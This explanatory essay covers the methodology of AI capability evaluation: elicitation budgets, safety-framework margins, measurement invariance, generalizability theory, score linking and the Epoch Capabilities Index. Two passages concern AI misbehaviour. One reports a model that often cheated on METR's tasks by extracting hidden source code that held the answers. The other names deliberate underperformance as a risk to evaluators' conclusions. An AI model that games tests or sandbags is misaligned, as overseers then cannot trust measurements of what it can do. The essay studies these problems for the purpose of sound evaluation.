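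One way to choose a budget is by cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that this falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as more money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants many successes cheaply. An attacker who needs only one success might pay more, and at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens the average run cost only about $10.

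### What success and failure can show

If model A repairs a program under Q without cheating or getting very lucky, it can do so under at least one protocol. If it fails under P, it might still succeed under a protocol that nobody has tried, so that failure alone does not support the claim that it cannot repair the program, which would have to hold for every protocol.

Even within one protocol, repeated failure does not prove that a model cannot do a task. A model that succeeds 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 failures do not rule out a success rate of 3 percent. At that rate, someone who made another 100 attempts and could recognise a success would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one.

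To argue from failures to a limit on what a model can do, an evaluator has to assume four things:

1. The claim covers a bounded set of protocols, such as those that use named tools and cost no more than $100 per task.
2. The evaluator searched this set with a stated amount of effort, including who did the work, for how long, and how many prompts and scaffolds they tried.
3. The search had reached diminishing returns, so that the latest changes added much less than the earlier ones.
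4. The model was not deliberately doing worse than it could.

The third assumption can fail suddenly. Successive small changes to a prompt may raise a score by less and less, and then a different kind of change may raise it a lot. For example, OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by enabling two settings.

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on the search by testing an easier skill that the dangerous one requires. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that consistent success on a set of hacking challenges is probably a minimum requirement for helping with real attacks, so failure can rule that help out. The inference is sound if the easier skill is necessary. A poor protocol is also less likely to hide an easy skill completely, though it still might. Once a model passes the easier test, the argument no longer applies and the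 evaluator needs a harder test.

Successes can also be doubtful. METR (2026) could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
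| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting these runs as successes credits the model with tasks it did not solve, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of them without cheating. METR had met the same problem on a smaller scale with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes when cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted as success.

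### Credit for the search

Evaluators learn little about a model from its maximum score if they set no limit on the search. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 0.1 percent chance of being right on each try, but a 98 percent chance of being right at least once in 4,096 tries. Any success comes from the checker that picks out the correct guess. Scaffolds can likewise raise the score by supplying a plan or trying every option in turn.

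The result also depends on whether evaluators choose one protocol for the whole benchmark or the best protocol for each task. Model A passed 1,200 of the 2,000 tasks under P and 1,500 under Q, so its better score under a single protocol is 75%. Counting every task it passed under either protocol would give a score between 75% and 100%, depending on how much the two sets overlap. An evaluator who had to choose protocols in advance could match that combined score only by knowing which one to use for each task.

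METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical composite agent to see how long a horizon its tasks could measure. The composite did as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. Its horizon was about 10 hours, almost four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR points out that this method favors whichever agent got luckiest on each task, and doubts that anyone could build an agent nearly as good if it had only one attempt per task.

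People can also be part of the search. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends letting a person step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. This can reveal more of what the agent can do. But if the person also corrects the agent's plan, the result measures the person and the agent together. Evaluators can keep the maximum meaningful by recording such help and counting every attempt, check and hour of tuning toward the stated budget.

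### Elicitation and safety margins

Claims about a model's maximum performance matter a great deal under developers' safety frameworks, the policies companies use to decide which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. A model that scores below a threshold may still be past it, because evaluators may not have found the best score available within the relevant budget. The difference between that best score and the one they obtained is called the elicitation gap. Evaluators can allow for the gap by searching harder for a better score, or by requiring the score to fall well short of the threshold.

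Evaluators need evidence for the size of such a margin. Suppose a framework sets a threshold of 70, and an evaluator tests model A only under P, where it scores 60, then adds a margin of 8 points. The total of 68 is below the threshold, but the model scores 75 under Q. The evaluator might have avoided this mistake by basing the margin on how much the scores of similar models had risen under better protocols.

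METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse. It also recalculated the model's time horizon without seven faulty tasks, which raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this. METR then projected the horizons of OpenAI's models forward to April 2026, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similar models 60 days before release. The high end of the projection was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR adopted a more cautious bound of 20 hours, which it still considered too short for models to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

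This margin mainly covers progress in later models, though it leaves some room for better elicitation of the current one. METR was also less worried about underestimating the risk because agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

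Anthropic took another approach in its February 2026 risk report, because Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The three months were an allowance for elicitation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the survey inadequate. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 percent, which could mean 1 percent or 49. Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually, which might have pushed them towards lower ones. METR particularly doubted that employees could judge how far elicitation could take a model they had not used much.

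METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1 percent". Better surveys may become more important as tests run out of tasks that models fail, because evaluators then have few failures from which to infer a model's limit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of time-horizon tasks as nearly saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated.

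METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Users collectively try far more protocols than any evaluator can. However, public use starts only after release, and most users have neither the budget nor the motive to find a model's maximum performance.

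## Tests for a common quantity across protocols

An evaluator can run the same models under several protocols and compare the scores. If the protocols all measure one quantity, the scores should follow certain patterns. The weakest is that the models rank in the same order under every protocol, a stricter one is that model and protocol have additive effects, and the strictest is measurement invariance. Scores that fit a stricter pattern permit more conclusions.

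### Stable order

The order of the models is stable if they change rank between protocols no more than chance would explain. An increasing function can then convert scores from one protocol to another for the models tested, so the evaluator can tell which of two models has more of whatever the protocols measure, but not how much more.

Model A scores lower than model B under P (60 versus 66) but higher under Q (75 versus 70), so no increasing function can convert their P scores into Q scores. Rescaling both sets of scores doesn't help. If increasing functions *f* and *g* turned P scores and Q scores into amounts of a single quantity, A would have less of it than B because *f*(60) < *f*(66), but also more of it than B because *g*(75) > *g*(70), which is a contradiction.

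The same ranking under two protocols is weak evidence of a common quantity when there are few models. Two unrelated rankings of three models match exactly one time in six, and of five models one time in 120. With more models, researchers usually report a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.9 means that 95 percent of pairs agree.

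In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a paper for a 2026 ICML workshop, Paul reports a rank correlation (τ) above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions. Scores fell on successor benchmarks. They dropped from 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, though the ranking held, and from 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Paul concludes that reliable scores are enough for a ranking, but that a claim about capability also needs evidence that performance carries over to new kinds of task.

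These comparisons change the questions or the whole benchmark, so they don't isolate the effect of the protocol. The protocol may still have contributed to the largest drop, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the scaffold.

A high rank correlation can also hide changes in order among the leading models, where they matter most. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 leaves about ten pairs reversed, and all ten could be among the leading models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared a public leaderboard's ranking of more than 4,000 models with a ranking based on a statistical estimate of general ability. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was 0.86. About 90 percent of the models in the top tenth of the leaderboard were also in the top tenth of the other ranking, but only one model was in the top 1 percent of both.

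### Additive effects

Additivity requires each model to contribute a fixed amount to the score, and each protocol another fixed amount, on some suitable scale. In symbols,

*h*(S(*m*, *p*)) = *a*(*m*) + *b*(*p*),

where *h* is an increasing function, *a*(*m*) is the model's contribution and *b*(*p*) is the protocol's. An evaluator who knows *h* and *b* can remove the protocol's contribution and compare a model tested only under P with a model tested only under Q. The sizes of the gaps between models also become meaningful.

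The gains in points need not be equal. Suppose a protocol triples every model's odds of solving a task. A model that scored 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) rises to 75 percent (3 to 1), and a model that scored 75 percent rises to 90 percent (9 to 1). The gains are 25 and 15 points, but both equal log 3 on a log-odds scale. An evaluator who doesn't know the right scale in advance needs a test for additivity that uses only the order of the scores.

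The theory of conjoint measurement supplies one test. Gérard Debreu published a version of the theory in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey another in 1964. They asked when an attribute can be a quantity even though nobody can add two amounts of it directly, the way we add lengths by laying two rods end to end. One requirement, called single cancellation, is that models rank in the same order under every protocol, and that protocols rank in the same order, from lowest scores to highest, for every model.

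The next requirement is double cancellation. For models J, K and L and protocols 1, 2 and 3, it states that

if S(L, 2) ≥ S(K, 1) and S(K, 3) ≥ S(J, 2), then S(L, 3) ≥ S(J, 1).

If the effects are additive, the two "if" clauses mean that *a*(L) + *b*(2) ≥ *a*(K) + *b*(1) and *a*(K) + *b*(3) ≥ *a*(J) + *b*(2). Adding these inequalities and canceling *a*(K) and *b*(2) from both sides gives *a*(L) + *b*(3) ≥ *a*(J) + *b*(1). In other words, if moving from protocol 1 to 2 makes up for K's lead over L, and moving from 2 to 3 makes up for J's lead over K, then moving from 1 to 3 must make up for J's lead over L.

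Here is an invented table to check:

| | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 54 | 64 | 75 |
| Model K | 40 | 55 | 66 |
| Model L | 30 | 42 | 50 |

There are no crossovers, since J leads K and K leads L in every column. Both "if" clauses hold, because L's 42 under protocol 2 is above K's 40 under protocol 1, and K's 66 under protocol 3 is above J's 64 under protocol 2. But L's 50 under protocol 3 is below J's 54 under protocol 1, so double cancellation fails and no rescaling can make these scores additive.

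If L had scored 58 under protocol 3, the table would have passed. We could then give L, K and J the values 0, 2 and 4, and protocols 1, 2 and 3 the values 0, 3 and 6. Adding each model's value to each protocol's value puts all nine scores in the right order, from 0 for L under protocol 1 to 10 for J under protocol 3. On this scale, J is as far above K as K is above L, although the raw gaps under protocol 1 are 14 and 10 points. Other values would also fit these nine scores, so an evaluator would need more models and protocols to determine the spacing.

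Sampling error makes the test hard to use. With 2,000 tasks per score, the gaps between 42 and 40 and between 66 and 64 are each about 1.3 standard errors, so the table doesn't firmly establish a violation. Critics have cited noisy data as one reason psychologists rarely use conjoint measurement, though statisticians have since developed versions of the test that allow for noise.

Passing the test doesn't show what the quantity is. If every protocol rewarded the same mixture of coding skill and compliance with formatting rules, the scores could be perfectly additive, and they would consistently measure that mixture.

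### Measurement invariance

Psychologists use a stricter condition to decide whether a test works in the same way for different groups of people. Let *X* be the score and θ the level of the attribute that the test is meant to measure. With protocols in place of groups, measurement invariance requires

P(*X* | θ, *p*) = P(*X* | θ),

where P stands for probability. For models at the same level of the attribute, the protocol then makes no difference to the distribution of scores. A protocol that adds ten points to every model's score can satisfy additivity but fails this condition. When invariance holds, a 60 means the same under either protocol, and an evaluator can put scores from both in one ranking without converting them.

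*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against testing AI systems with tests made for humans, describes a weaker form. In a common model, the score on question *i* is

*X*ᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ,

where νᵢ is the expected score when θ is zero, λᵢ is how steeply the score rises with the attribute, and εᵢ is noise. Metric invariance requires only λᵢ to be the same in each group. A question can then be easier for one group, so comparing levels between groups is unsafe, but a given gap in the attribute produces the same gap in scores.

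Testing for invariance is difficult because nobody observes θ directly. A standard method compares people of equal overall ability and looks for questions that one group still finds harder, a pattern called differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that this method doesn't suit language models taking the same benchmark in several languages, because the language itself affects their overall performance and leaves no clear way to match them on ability. The study instead ranks the questions by estimated properties such as difficulty and checks whether the order stays the same across languages. According to the paper, no earlier work was known to have systematically tested benchmarks for invariance across languages.

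Evaluators who compare protocols have an advantage over psychologists who compare groups, because they can run the same model under both protocols. If θ belongs to the model alone, it is the same in both runs, so invariance implies the same expected score. Models A and B both fail this test, because they score higher under Q than under P and chance does not explain either gain. As Tal's argument implies, these failures alone don't show whether one protocol is in error or the two measure different things.

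Invariance may still hold for some tasks. On the short repairs, each model's scores under P and Q differed by only a point or two, which chance could explain. Nearly all of the gain from P to Q came from the long repairs. The evidence is therefore compatible with P and Q measuring the same quantity on short repairs, where the record may never grow long enough for P to delete anything.

The total scores do not show this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each response with the test conditions. Its repository holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, along with the original question and the exact input the model received.

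### Splitting scores into effects

Strict pass-or-fail conditions don't show how badly a set of protocols fails. Generalizability theory does, by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. For models A and B, each score is the overall mean of 67.75 plus three effects:

| Score | Model effect | Protocol effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A under P: 60 | −0.25 | −4.75 | −2.75 |
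| A under Q: 75 | −0.25 | +4.75 | +2.75 |
| B under P: 66 | +0.25 | −4.75 | +2.75 |
| B under Q: 70 | +0.25 | +4.75 | −2.75 |

The models differ by 0.5 points on average and the protocols by 9.5. The interaction is what remains after accounting for these average differences, and it arises because A gains 11 points more than B from the move to Q.

The protocol effect cancels out when the evaluator compares A with B under the same protocols, but it remains in an absolute claim, such as that a model scores above a threshold of 70. The interaction affects both kinds of claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* therefore distinguishes relative error, which can change the ranking of the things being measured, from absolute error, which also includes effects that shift all of them together.

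Averaging over more protocols reduces the interaction's influence slowly. If P and Q are random draws from a large set of acceptable protocols, the usual estimate of the interaction's standard deviation is 5.5 points, and the gap between two models' averages over *n* protocols has a standard error of 5.5 × √(2/*n*). With two protocols, the standard error is 5.5 points, eleven times B's lead. Reducing it to one point would take 61 protocols. The estimate is very rough because it is based on two models and two protocols, but it shows why a few extra protocols may not settle a close ranking.

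If P and Q are instead the only protocols of interest, the average over both is a well-defined quantity and the interaction does not add error to it. The conclusion then applies only to P and Q. Generalizability theory calls protocols fixed in this case and random in the previous one.

Repeating P many times doesn't help either, because P gives model B the same advantage every time. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* argues that when language models rate people's writing, close agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used.

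*Agent Evaluation Reliability* turns this reasoning into a formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models:

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/*n*_T + σ²_MS/*n*_S + σ²_R/(*n*_T*n*_S)).

Here σ²_M is the variance of lasting differences between models, σ²_MT is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, σ²_MS is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and σ²_R is the remaining variance. *n*_T and *n*_S are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks does not reduce σ²_MS/*n*_S, so if σ²_MS is as large as σ²_M, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four.

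On nine agent benchmarks, estimated reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold. Reliability is higher for combinations because a model's fit with its scaffold then counts as part of what the benchmark measures. Unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

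Each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are uncertain. Repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task were also rare, so it was impossible to tell whether a scaffold had helped a particular model on a particular task or the scores had differed by chance.

### What other studies have varied

Most studies of this kind split the variation in other ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have added uncertainty from which questions the benchmark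 happens to contain.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which treats the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of effects, such as the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. This method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency across attempts at the same question. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the AI models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. They were more consistent across attempts on the table problems, but there was more variation between those problems.

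AI 800-3 separates the effects of models, questions and repeated attempts, but not of protocols. The same method could estimate the effects studied here if the data covered several protocols. An evaluator would add one term for the protocol and another for the interaction between model and protocol.

Hardy and colleagues also have no separate component for the protocol. In their leaderboard data, 43 percent of the variance in scores came from differences between benchmarks, mainly in difficulty, and about 9 percent from who had contributed the model. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) varied the prompt, using a plain version, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates document retrieval. Prompt effects, including interactions with the model, were small compared with other sources of variation. Interactions may therefore be small for some parts of a protocol and large for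 others, so a reliability estimate for prompts doesn't apply to scaffolds.

### Agreement across methods

Correlations across many models provide a different kind of evidence. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same attribute, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different attributes. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations for several traits, each measured by several methods.

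Suppose that an evaluator tests 50 models on code repair and mathematics, each under P and Q, and finds these correlations:

| | Repair, P | Repair, Q | Maths, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, Q | 0.80 | | |
| Maths, P | 0.60 | 0.45 | |
| Maths, Q | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Repair scores under P and Q correlate at 0.80, which supports the view that they measure a common quantity. This is higher than the 0.60 correlation between repair and mathematics scores under the same protocol, which suggests that the protocols don't simply measure how well a model works with the scaffold. If the two correlations were swapped, a model's score would depend more on the protocol than on the subject, and P and Q would be unlikely to measure the same skill.

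In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, grouping the benchmarks by what their developers intended to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often correlated as strongly with each other as with benchmarks in their own group. Model rankings on one measure from BBQ, a bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. In BBQ, a model might be asked which of two gym-goers is strong when the passage doesn't contain the answer, so it can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

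Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format for collecting and grading answers predicted similar model rankings better (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). When Desai and colleagues classified formats only by whether a judge model did the grading, sharing a concept no longer helped to predict the correlations between rankings. This is the method effect that Campbell and Fiske warned about, and it suggests that a grading rule can affect which models a benchmark favours.

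Desai and colleagues ran every benchmark with no worked examples and a temperature of 1, so they mostly compared benchmarks rather than protocols. The closest they came to comparing protocols was checking their results against published ones from HELM, which gives models worked examples. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four with strict answer formats. They excluded those four from the main analysis. The averages are imprecise because the check covers just three models, and a rank correlation among three untied models can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

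One of their tests would work well for protocols. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the marks and predicted them twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. Separate abilities improved predictions much more for refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) than for knowledge and reasoning. An evaluator could run one benchmark under P and Q and make the same comparison. If separate abilities predicted the hidden marks no better than a shared one, that would be evidence that P and Q measure the same quantity.

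Developers often don't check whether scores measure a common quantity, even between benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. Just over half of the papers presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 35 percent compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

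### Whether the data can separate the explanations

Before collecting scores, an evaluator can check whether the planned test could settle the claim of interest. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, call this a protocol-level identifiability audit. The evaluator lists the rules that might be producing a model's answers, notes whether the claim is true under each rule, and works out what results each rule would produce in the test. The test can settle the claim only if every rule under which the claim is true produces different results from every rule under which it is false. Otherwise, more data of the same kind will not help.

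Luo and colleagues applied the audit to logic puzzles whose answer is true, false or unknown. Their claim required a model to answer the original puzzle correctly, change its answer correctly when an edit changes the solution, and keep its answer when an edit doesn't. The model had to do this for every assignment of the letters A, B and C to the three answers, and for two ways of reading its choice. They listed seven possible rules, including one that never changes the answer and one that changes it after any edit.

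On the original puzzles alone, all seven rules give the same results. Adding both kinds of edit splits the rules into three groups, adding the second way of reading the answer splits them into five groups, and adding all the letter assignments separates all seven. The full design has 36 combinations, but two well-chosen ones are enough to decide whether the claim is true.

In one experiment, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 62 percent of the original puzzles correctly but also responded correctly to both edits in only 32 percent of cases.

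An earlier experiment with the same models compared the two ways of reading an answer. Written replies contained a valid choice 46 percent of the time, while comparing the probabilities of the three options almost always gave one. In all 394 cases where both methods gave a valid answer, the answers matched, so the methods differed only in how often they gave one. Luo and colleagues found no reversal in the models' ranking. Their audit covers only the seven rules they listed, and another rule might require more observations.

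The same reasoning applies to model A's 15-point gain, which has three possible explanations: P deletes half-finished repairs, Q's extra rounds allow more real work, or those rounds give the model time to find published solutions on the web. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the gain.

| Explanation | P | Q | P with summaries | Q without web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
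| Lost repairs | 60 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| More real work | 60 | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Published solutions | 60 | 75 | 60 | 60 |

Running the two modified protocols can separate the explanations, which running P and Q on more tasks cannot do. Intermediate scores would suggest that several causes contributed, or that a cause not on the list did.

### Shared causes

Even a high correlation between P and Q scores might come from two different abilities that improve together. Suppose P scores depend on working with an incomplete record, Q scores depend on planning, and larger models are better at both. If model size contributes four times as much variance to each score as everything else combined, and the remaining influences are unrelated, the scores correlate at 0.8 overall but are uncorrelated among models of the same size.

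This concern is realistic because Hardy and colleagues found a general factor across leaderboard benchmarks that rose strongly with the number of parameters. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not remove such a factor. An evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing models of similar size or subtracting an estimate of general ability from each score. But if the subtraction also removes part of the ability being tested, two good measures may look unrelated.

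Correlations also do not determine how many abilities a set of items measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of four test items that fall into two correlated pairs. The items could measure two separate abilities that tend to go together, or a single general ability that affects all four items plus a narrower one for each pair. Both explanations can produce exactly the same correlations.

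The psychologist Denny Borsboom defines validity by causation rather than correlation. In his definition, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The chapter illustrates the difference with a coding benchmark taken from a tutorial website. The benchmark's rankings are stable and scores on its items correlate, but the top-scoring models are those that trained on the website, so the differences in scores come from memorization rather than coding ability.

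By this standard, P and Q measure a common quantity only if the same attribute causes differences in both sets of scores. An evaluator could look for this by changing the attribute, for example by training a copy of a model on repairs from unrelated software projects and testing it under both protocols. If repair skill drives both scores, both should rise. If training another copy to keep better notes raises its P score but not its Q score, P also depends on note-keeping. But training usually changes several skills at once, so the evaluator would also need to test each copy on tasks the training should not affect.

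## Converting scores between protocols

If scores under P and Q depend on the same attribute, an evaluator may want a rule for converting one kind of score into the other. Testing organisations have built such rules, which they call links, for school and university exams for about a century.

### Equating, concordance and prediction

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) classifies links between test scores by how the converted scores may be used. Equating, the strictest kind, adjusts for small differences in difficulty between editions of one test. After equating, a 600 on one edition of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, can replace a 600 on another for any purpose. Concordance aligns scores on two similar tests, such as the SAT and its rival, the ACT. Prediction estimates someone's score on a test they haven't taken.

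Equating and concordance both match the distributions of scores in a group that represents the test's users. If the group's scores have means μ_P and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, the simplest rule converts a score *x* under P into

*y* = μ_Q + (σ_Q / σ_P)(*x* − μ_P).

Prediction multiplies the slope by ρ, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

*y* = μ_Q + ρ(σ_Q / σ_P)(*x* − μ_P).

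Suppose both means are 50, the standard deviations are equal, and ρ is 0.8. A score of 70 under P converts to 70 by the first rule and 66 by the second. The second is lower because part of an unusually high P score probably won't carry over to Q. But predicting a P score from a Q score of 66 gives 62.8 rather than 70, so prediction cannot put both sets of scores on one scale.

Concordances depend on the group used to estimate them. In one comparison Moses describes, mathematics made up a quarter of the ACT total and half of the SAT total, and the conversion differed for men and women.

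### What equating would require of two protocols

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set out the theory behind one of five usual requirements for equating. Applied to P and Q, the five are:

1. Same construct. Both protocols must measure the same attribute, which no conversion formula can bring about.
2. Equal reliability. Scores under both must be equally precise. If P runs each task once and Q averages ten runs, a converted P score is still noisier than a real Q score.
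3. Symmetry. Converting a score from P to Q and back must return the original, which rules out prediction.
4. Equity. A developer who knows how able a model is must have no reason to prefer either protocol. This amounts to measurement invariance for the converted scores.
5. Population invariance. The rule must come out the same whichever models the evaluator estimates it from, such as models from different developers.

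*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on this list, treats equal reliability as more a convenience than a requirement. Moses keeps equal reliability and adds a sixth requirement, equal conditions of measurement, which covers instructions, timing, aids and scoring procedures. For an AI model, those conditions are the protocol. Scores from two different protocols therefore fail the sixth requirement by definition, and an evaluator can at best produce a good concordance between them.

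Moses describes the requirements as ideals that real tests never meet perfectly, so it matters how far a test falls short. School tests face a similar problem when they move from paper to computer. Some reviews found that scores were comparable more often than not, but studies of two large assessments found that mathematics questions were harder in digital form for fourth and eighth graders.

AI evaluators have the advantage that they can start a model afresh under each protocol, whereas a pupil who sits two tests may tire or learn from the first.

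### The attempt to link American school tests

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests of reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested that statistically linking existing tests could provide the same comparisons. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government, whether this was feasible.

The council's committee concluded in *Uncommon Measures* (1999) that it was not feasible to put the full array of state and commercial tests on a single scale, or to put individual pupils' scores from those tests on the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal assessment. Using fewer tests would not necessarily help unless the tests were very similar.

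The committee accepted that equating editions of the SAT resembles converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but warned that a conversion formula can mislead. Anyone can calculate a link between a reading test and a mathematics test, but a mathematics score doesn't show how well a pupil reads. Whether a link is valid depends on the tests' content, format and margins of error, how people use the scores, and the consequences attached to them.

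P and Q use the same 2,000 tasks, so they are more alike than most of those school tests were. The committee's finding applies more directly to attempts to combine different benchmarks.

### A conversion that fails

Suppose that an evaluator has tested five older models, the anchors, under both protocols:

| Anchor | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 43 |
| 3 | 50 | 54 |
| 4 | 60 | 63 |
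| 5 | 70 | 75 |

The best-fitting line predicts a Q score 4 points above the P score and is within one point of every anchor. Allowing for the small number of anchors, another model of the same kind should fall within about 4 points of the line 95 percent of the time. Model B falls exactly on the line, with 66 under P and 70 under Q.

Model C is new, and its developer trained it on records of work done in Q's scaffold. It scores 55 under P and 72 under Q. The line converts 55 to 59, 13 points too low and far outside the margin. An evaluator who had only C's P score would place it 11 points behind B under Q, when it is 2 points ahead.

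The close fit did not reveal this because none of the anchors had C's training. Adding C to the anchors doesn't fix the rule. The new line predicts 61 for C, still 11 too low, and 73 for B, 3 too high.

Population invariance has failed. Dorans and Holland propose measuring such failures by the root-mean-square difference between the links for separate groups and the link for everyone. If 80 percent of models gain 4 points under Q and 20 percent gain 17, as C does, the link for everyone adds 6.6 points. That is 2.6 points too many for the first group and 10.4 too few for the second, so the root-mean-square difference is √(0.8 × 2.6² + 0.2 × 10.4²), or 5.2 points. Separate links for the two groups would be more accurate, but the evaluator would have to know how each model was trained.

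### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links whole benchmarks to one another. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who give each AI model *m* a capability C_m and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score, as a fraction, is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

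This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Item response models often use the same curve for single questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to benchmark averages because results for single questions are often unavailable.

Benchmarks can be linked through models that were tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model only on a hard one, and a third model on both. Let both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and let the easy one have a difficulty of 0.

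1. The old model scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
2. The third model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2.
3. The third model scores 27 percent on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty one unit above the model's capability, at 3.
4. The new model scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit above 3, at 4.

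The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although they have no benchmark in common. In practice, a program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now reports values for 264 models.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no stated uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

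Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI corrects for guessing and faulty questions. If guessing earns a fraction *g* and the highest attainable score is *c*, a raw score *s* becomes (*s* − *g*) / (*c* − *g*). On a test with four options per question, 70 percent becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 60 percent. About 43 percent of the problems in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath turned out to be faulty. With a ceiling of 57 percent and no correction for guessing, a raw score of 28.5 percent becomes 50 percent.

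Epoch AI also drops models with fewer than four scores. It uses each model's best result across settings, and the best setting can differ between benchmarks, so an index value may not correspond to any single protocol.

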